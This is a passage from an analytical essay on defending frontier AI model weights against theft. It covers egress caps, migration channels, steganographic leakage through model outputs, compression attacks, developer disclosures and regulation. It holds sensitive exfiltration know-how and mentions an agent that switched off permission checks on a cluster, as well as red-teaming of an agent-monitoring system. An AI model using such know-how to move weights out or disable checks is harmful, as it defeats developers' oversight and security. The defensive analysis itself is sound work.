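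The extra time helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it before it finishes. Suppose the security team has a 20 per cent chance of noticing on any given day. Its chance of catching the theft is about 4 per cent if the transfer takes 4.4 hours, but 98 per cent if it takes 18.5 days. If the thief needs only a tenth of the data, the transfer takes 1.9 days at the slower speed and the chance falls to about 34 per cent.

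These figures are illustrative, and a maintenance pretext could make them much worse. If everyone thinks the traffic belongs to an approved backup, the daily chance of noticing the theft may be close to zero. An egress limit therefore needs alarms that compare traffic with the planned work. Anthropic described using unusual bandwidth as a signal for blocking suspicious traffic. It also said that it had to work out how data leaves its internal systems when it introduced the limits, which helped with detection.

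The limit has to apply to the combined traffic from every environment that holds a copy. Five environments, each capped at 10 megabits per second, can together send 50 megabits per second, which is enough to transfer 2 terabytes in 3.7 days.

A deceived administrator can raise a limit on outbound traffic if it is set in software, but not if it is imposed by a slow cable. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires limits in hardware, and suggests capping outbound traffic at about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For 2 terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 25 kilobits per second.

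Such a tight limit would be difficult for a busy public service. Rinberg and colleagues noted that traffic in and out of data centres serving models often reaches hundreds of gigabytes a day. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about limits on outbound traffic. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Their effect probably varies between environments. A backup store rarely needs to send anything out, so a tight cap would cause little disruption there. Servers that answer customers need a looser cap, along with checks on what they send.

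### Letting a genuine migration through

An egress limit slows a genuine migration as much as a theft. Few developers would wait 18.5 days for one model to reach a new data centre, especially if they had several to move. Engineers would therefore need an exception to the limit, and someone using a maintenance pretext may ask for the same exception.

Raising the general limit on outbound traffic would be the most dangerous way to provide more bandwidth. If staff raised the limit to 1 gigabit per second for a day, 10.8 terabytes could leave, enough for five copies of a 2-terabyte model. Unless another control restricted the destination, those copies could go anywhere.

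A separate channel is safer. It connects only the old and new protected environments and stays closed between migrations, while the normal limit still applies to all other traffic. The channel can also count the data sent and close after the agreed amount. At 10 gigabits per second, it would need to stay open for only about 27 minutes to transfer 2 terabytes.

The developer should register possible destinations before anyone asks to use them. Each entry has to identify particular machines or accounts, not just a cloud provider, because a thief could rent space from the same provider. The destination can prove its identity with a cryptographic key or through attestation. Trusting a destination too broadly can let data out, as happened with Anthropic's network filter.

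An attacker might respond by trying to register a false destination, so registration should require independent approval and a waiting period of perhaps a week, with notice to the teams that run storage and networks and to the people who pay for them. A real data centre has contracts, delivery dates and bills that those people can check. Different people should approve the copy and open the channel, and those who open it should check with the destination's owner.

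The sender can also encrypt the copy for the registered destination. The key system would release the key only after the new machines passed attestation and someone made a final check. If the team discovered the deception after the data had left but before the key was released, it could destroy the key, leaving the recipient with an unreadable file.

None of this helps if the destination is genuine but a thief already controls it. The channel would then deliver a complete copy at full speed, and the key system might decrypt it. A new site has to meet the same security standard as the old one before the developer registers it.

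### Checking the model's answers for hidden data

A developer can't block all outbound traffic from the servers that answer customers. Someone who controlled one of those servers could use steganography to hide pieces of the weights in its answers. In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed detecting this by checking whether the model would have produced each answer.

The method has four steps:

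1. A gateway logs each request and answer, the version of the model, and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the logs and runs the same model on them.
3. The server estimates how likely an honest machine would have been to choose each token, given the seed.
4. Security staff investigate answers, users or machines with too many unlikely tokens.

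A model normally picks at random among several plausible next tokens, which leaves plenty of room to hide data. Once the random seed is known, almost every choice is fixed, but small numerical differences between runs leave some doubt. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens had more than one plausible choice. A thief who wanted to avoid detection could hide data only in those tokens. Rinberg and colleagues can therefore calculate a maximum rate of hidden transfer without guessing which technique the thief would use.

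Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. The server also needs to check only some answers. If 1 per cent contained hidden data, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of about 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100.

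Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights, the checks limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of roughly one.

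The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for this result below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but its list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01 per cent. The difference matters because the rate applies to individual tokens. If errors were independent, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at the lower rate, compared with about 99 per cent at the higher one. Security staff would have to combine scores from many tokens before acting, and the paper leaves each developer to decide how.

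The claimed slowdown also assumes that the logs are complete, that the thief cannot control the seeds or predict which answers the server will check, and that the checking server is itself secure. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. The 200-fold figure applies to a thief who tries to stay below the detection threshold. A faster theft should trigger an alarm, but someone must still respond to stop it.

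This method would not detect a false migration, because the weights would leave through the migration channel and never appear in an answer. Rinberg and colleagues present it as one defence among several. They also recommend blocking any outgoing server message that does not match an incoming request.

Output checking could help if someone used a maintenance pretext to persuade an engineer to install altered software on the servers. If the change affected the model's answers, they might no longer match those from the trusted version on the checking server. An ordinary fault after a genuine upgrade could also cause a mismatch. A different team should control the trusted version, or the same false request could lead staff to alter both versions.

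### Defences against compression

Brown, Rivera and colleagues reported in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026) that compression weakens the protection a model's file size provides. They tested three defences, with mixed results.

One measure was to fine-tune a small model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the difficulty by only 3 to 10 per cent. A theft that took ten days under a cap on outbound traffic would then take about eleven at best, which is a small gain for altering the model.

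Another defence regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times won't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about the defence could undo the transformation. Recovering a whole model appeared much harder than recovering one layer, but a developer shouldn't rely on the transformation to protect a stolen copy.

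Brown and colleagues considered forensic watermarks the most promising of the three. A watermark is a hidden label in the weights. Theirs used 128 bits to record when and where the copy existed. Adding one to a single layer took about a tenth of a second on an AI chip, and the label remained fully readable after further fine-tuning. They did not test whether someone could remove it deliberately.

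Giving each copy a different watermark would make a copy inventory more useful. Investigators who recovered a stolen file could tell which copy it came from, then look up who had requested and approved that copy. They would need the file itself to read the watermark, so a thief who ran the model in private might never be traced.

Brown and colleagues also discussed limits on traffic between a developer's internal systems, though they did not test them. Services that produce images, speech or video need far more outbound capacity than a text model. If the language model's weights are stored on separate servers with a slow connection to the rest, the developer can tightly limit traffic from those servers while other systems send large files to customers.

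## What AI developers disclose about their weight security

Outsiders learn about most of these defences only when a developer chooses to describe them in safety policies, risk reports or sometimes documents for investors. A developer may have controls it doesn't mention, because some security measures work better when attackers don't know about them.

### Which attackers the developers plan for

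Anthropic introduced its current protections for model weights in May 2025 and aimed them at attackers other than states. It expected that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". The protections are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards for the company's more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Claude Sonnet 4 was then the most capable model with only the lighter ASL-2 protections.

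Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, listed the attackers that ASL-3 security was supposed to stop: criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once. The list excluded about ten organisations with resources similar to a state's, as well as state programmes that target Anthropic specifically.

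Anthropic kept roughly the same boundary in its August 2026 risk report, which still leaves sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws out of scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop these attackers. It expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing capacity at suppliers whose security varies. Blocking other ways to extract a model's abilities, such as distillation, makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

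For maintenance pretexts, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters more than the exclusion of states. In version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced, Anthropic defined these insiders by their access, not their skill or motives. The term covered anyone who had persistent access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. These are the people an impostor would most want to deceive. If a criminal group tricked one of them into copying the weights, the group would be in scope, but the engineer who made the copy would be an excluded insider. Anthropic probably meant to exclude only disloyal staff, but the definition left unclear whether deceived staff were excluded too.

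Other developers define their security standards differently. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI described security strong enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends about level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders, so a developer could meet that recommendation and still be poorly prepared for a false request to an authorised engineer. Google DeepMind's actual security may be stricter than its recommended minimum.

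Meta was less specific in February 2025, promising to protect its riskiest models against hacking and exfiltration as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that sophisticated attackers with strategic aims were pursuing AI technology, but that statement is not a promise to stop them. Companies revise these documents often, and newer versions may set different standards.

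### Ten controls and six redacted caveats

Anthropic lists ten controls in the weight-security appendix of its August report. Five of them would do little to stop an honest engineer who believed a false maintenance story, because the engineer would satisfy them during ordinary work.

| Control | Effect on a deceived engineer |
|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Little: the engineer has a key |
| Device authorisation | Little: the laptop is an approved one |
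| Rules on network location | Little: the engineer connects from an approved place |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Little: the engineer can log in again |
| List of permitted programs | Little, if the engineer uses a genuine copying tool |
| Two-party approval for weight access | A second person may refuse |
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | The copy takes longer |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | May block the destination |
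| Network segmentation | May leave no route to the destination |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | May raise an alarm |

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls but redacted the caveats from the public version and did not say which six controls they apply to. Only five controls are in the first half of the table, so at least one of the other five, which could still stop a deceived engineer, must have a caveat. That caveat may be trivial, such as a short delay in an alert, or it may be a large exception to two-party approval.

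Some people outside the security team can read redacted text. In an April 2026 report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would show the full version to an internal team that tests its arguments, to technical employees more broadly and to some external reviewers, whom it would also ask whether the redactions were appropriate. For a pilot report the year before, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This access makes it harder for the company to hide an embarrassing fact by calling it sensitive, but readers cannot test a control by reading a description of it.

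The August report impressed thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports. Anthropic had revealed alarming information it had no obligation to disclose, and thezvi thought somewhat better of the company for this, provided it had not left out the worst without saying so.

Other developers have also published some information about their approval rules. In 2024 OpenAI described an internal service that sends requests for sensitive resources, including weights, to designated approvers. The service can require more than one approval and make the access expire. Meta's 2025 framework limits access to models at its highest risk level to a small number of experts. That leaves few people for an attacker to target with a false request, although the experts' published research may make them easy to identify.

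### The security work of 2026

In the April report, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors created significant risks with Mythos Preview, but it thought more capable models would need a higher standard of work.

By then the company had begun a major effort to improve its security. In early April its security team concluded that the danger was growing faster than the defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were also using autonomous agents on a scale the existing access controls had not been designed for. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

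Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This is stronger than a bandwidth cap, which would still let a server send out a file slowly. Someone with a false migration story may also now have to ask for an exception to the network rule, where once an engineer could have started the copy alone. That gives other staff a chance to question the request. The protection then depends on how Anthropic grants exceptions, and the company has published little about that.

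Anthropic also made its internal services verify one another's identity before they communicate. It retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments in which its programs run, and expanded monitoring of individual machines. Removing old configurations matters because outdated instructions led an agent to switch off permission checks on a sensitive cluster.

In November the company went further and postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the time to improve both the security of the weights and the model's alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would be longer if progress was unsatisfactory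 by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely, though he opposes a complete halt.

The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

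Earlier in the month, Anthropic had told investors about a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing described a pause in pretraining to strengthen protection against weight theft. This is probably the same delay Amodei described, though he also gave alignment as a reason. The company also warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and affect its revenue.

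Press accounts differ on what Anthropic postponed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a pause in the release of a finished model, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Rojas and Ortutay, 2026) described a delay in training. They may differ because Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. That pause concerned misuse by customers and had little to do with theft.

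The training delay makes sense as a security measure because engineers can rebuild a cluster more easily before it holds valuable weights than during a training run. It is also better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a written commitment, since idle time on frontier hardware is expensive. But the delay shows only that the company thought its protections needed work, not that six weeks was enough or that the work included the procedures an attacker would exploit with a false maintenance request.

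Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is replacing third-party components of its software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. This leaves fewer companies whose updates Anthropic has to trust and whose support staff an impostor could imitate. However, the replacement code will have had less testing by other users, and the change does not address the risk from suppliers that own the computers. According to Deutscher, OpenAI's leaders wrote that their company had taken a step similar to the training delay with its own next flagship model.

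### Do cloud companies count as insiders?

In a LessWrong post, Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the forum, argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting version 2.2 of its own policy. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, he wrote, but its models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of those companies supported a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights. Habryka concluded that Anthropic could not be well protected against such a team and was therefore breaking its promise.

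Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every deployment environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions, but he would not discuss particular partners. Habryka answered that this would settle the matter if it meant that a provider could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. Clinton later pointed instead to Anthropic's 14 May change to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders.

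Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also thought the May change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. Karnofsky thought "insider" naturally included people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited a definition from CISA, while Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's own staff, perhaps with some contractors. The policy's list of attackers named "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams, which supports Habryka's reading. Habryka added that if anyone with access to the machines was an insider, Anthropic could give its weights to a rival's chief executive without breaking the policy.

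Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's security promise, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. Habryka replied that the policy referred to access to *systems* that process weights, which a data-centre executive could get by walking up to a machine. Karnofsky conceded that he had meant authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking colleagues he didn't know why the policy was worded differently. He said he would press for a clearer version.

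Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed less about the danger. Habryka gave about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. Karnofsky doubted that executives would support a theft at all, and worried more about terrorists and other small groups. He also pointed out that people who can log in to a machine can't necessarily copy the weights it holds.

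Habryka had the stronger argument about wording. A reader who saw "corporate espionage teams" on a list of attackers would expect the list to include the teams at three of the world's largest companies. But that doesn't show the weights were poorly protected, because nobody in the exchange had public evidence about what a provider's technicians can read.

Executive-backed theft is also unlikely. Deceiving a technician at a cloud provider requires only a convincing work order, not a conspiracy. Anthropic's promise might also exclude that technician under the broad definition of an insider, but under the narrow one the company would still be responsible for stopping the theft. Anthropic can't train the provider's staff or run its help desk, so it has to rely mainly on technical protections such as confidential computing.

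### Who checks from outside

A company's description of its own security is hard to trust unless someone else verifies it. Amodei has invited outside evaluators to work inside Anthropic, and Johnson reported that METR, the biological risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture now have "employee-like access". This access doesn't mean that any of them has tried to obtain the weights.

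In the nearest published example, which involved a different defence, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic had missed these problems even though it had written at length about monitoring. A similar test of access to weights would be more informative than another review of documents.

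OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lists regular third-party audits among the security controls for models that reach its "High" capability level. Such audits can check whether a company follows a recognised standard, but they may reveal little about how an administrator would respond to a persuasive call unless they include a test call.

Most independent reviews of safety frameworks rely on what companies publish. METR's 2025 comparison of frontier safety policies listed weight security as a common element, which shows that developers accept the need for it but not that they do it well. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and both xAI and Meta a D. Those grades combine 33 indicators on subjects ranging from current harms to corporate governance, so they are a poor guide to which company's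 weights would be hardest to steal. They also reward openness, so a secretive company with excellent security could do badly.

Deutscher reported that Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments whenever a company starts developing a new model or deploys one internally, with oversight from a federal agency or a licensed private auditor. The auditors would simulate attacks to test how well a developer protects its weights. These could include false support calls as well as attempts to exploit software.

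### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

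SB 53 lets each developer set its own security standard, including which attackers to plan for, whether to require a second approver and how often to test its staff. Developers may also redact information to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity or the public, but they must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as they safely can. Anthropic noted in its February report that it deals with such legal requirements in separate documents, so its risk reports are not a complete record of how it complies.

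The law makes vague promises riskier. A large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A disagreement like the one between Habryka and Karnofsky could now matter in court if the disputed wording were in a company's legal framework.

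SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could lose a complete copy of its weights to a false migration request and have no duty under that provision to report it until somebody was hurt. This gap is serious because the thief may use the model secretly for months, and other developers would benefit from an early warning.

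The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta still has to obey the Act but can show compliance by other means.

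The Code is much more detailed than SB 53. Signatories must set a security goal that identifies the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They also agree to measures such as keeping a register of every place where they store weights, using strong encryption, and limiting which people and programs can access the weights. They may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

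| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law in California | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| Attackers | Developer decides | Developer decides, but must include non-state outsiders and insiders |
| Specific controls | None | Many, with alternatives allowed |
| Stolen weights | Report if the theft causes death or injury | Report a serious breach, normally within five days |
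| Public information | Framework, with redactions | Summaries where needed to address serious risks |

The Code is weaker on social engineering. The measure it lists for reducing that risk is filtering email for suspicious links, attachments and other phishing attempts. Email filters don't stop phone calls to the help desk, which is how some of the most damaging breaches began. Other provisions, such as security testing through simulated attacks, could cover calls if the developer chose to include them. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to publish how its staff performed in such tests.

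### Results that nobody publishes

No frontier developer appears to have published how often its employees comply with false requests for access to weights, or for steps that lead to it. Anthropic has come closest with the exercise in which a deceived employee passed a harmful request to Claude, but the published result covers only the model's response. It doesn't show how many employees would have been fooled or whether a second approver would have intervened.

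Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If a company disclosed that its storage engineers had been deceived by a particular pretext, attackers would know whom to contact and what to tell them. A software flaw usually stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, but warning staff is less reliable, since earlier experiments found that the effect of a warning can fade within weeks. During the dispute over cloud providers, Habryka acknowledged that details which let outsiders verify a defence can also help someone attack it.

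In its August report, Anthropic withheld details of some weaknesses in its monitoring, partly to keep them out of search indexes and the data used to train future models. This is another reason for caution about publishing a detailed account of how staff were deceived, since it could end up in the training data of a model that writes persuasive messages.

The case for publishing the results is stronger than the case for publishing the methods. An overall failure rate would help an attacker very little, since criminals already know that social engineering often works. The public and other developers would learn much more from it than from a list of controls. Anthropic's list includes two-party approval, for example, but readers, including regulators deciding whether to require such a control, can't tell whether approvers reject nine false requests in ten or one in ten.

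Companies might also learn from one another's failures. If three developers found that false requests usually succeeded through emergency access, others could check their own emergency access before anyone attacked it. Amodei argues that competition can spread good practices, because a company known for a responsible practice recruits more easily, which leads rivals to copy the practice. Publishing test results could spread the same way. However, a company with poor results would be reluctant to go first, and without a common rule, the developer that tested itself most honestly might look the least secure.

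A success rate reported on its own could also mislead. It depends heavily on the pretext used, as it did at UC San Diego Health, so a company could improve its score by choosing an unconvincing one. Small tests are also easy to overinterpret. If 20 false requests all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 100 all failed, the limit would be about 3 per cent.

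Developers could publish useful information about their tests without disclosing the pretexts used. A summary might give the number of attempts, the kinds of staff and suppliers tested, who designed the tests and how far each attempt got. Deceiving a help-desk worker into resetting an account that could reach weights would be much more serious than getting an ordinary email account reset. Outside evaluators could read the full results, as METR did with the redacted parts of the 2025 pilot report, and confirm that the tests were realistic. The developer could wait to publish until it had changed the procedure that failed.
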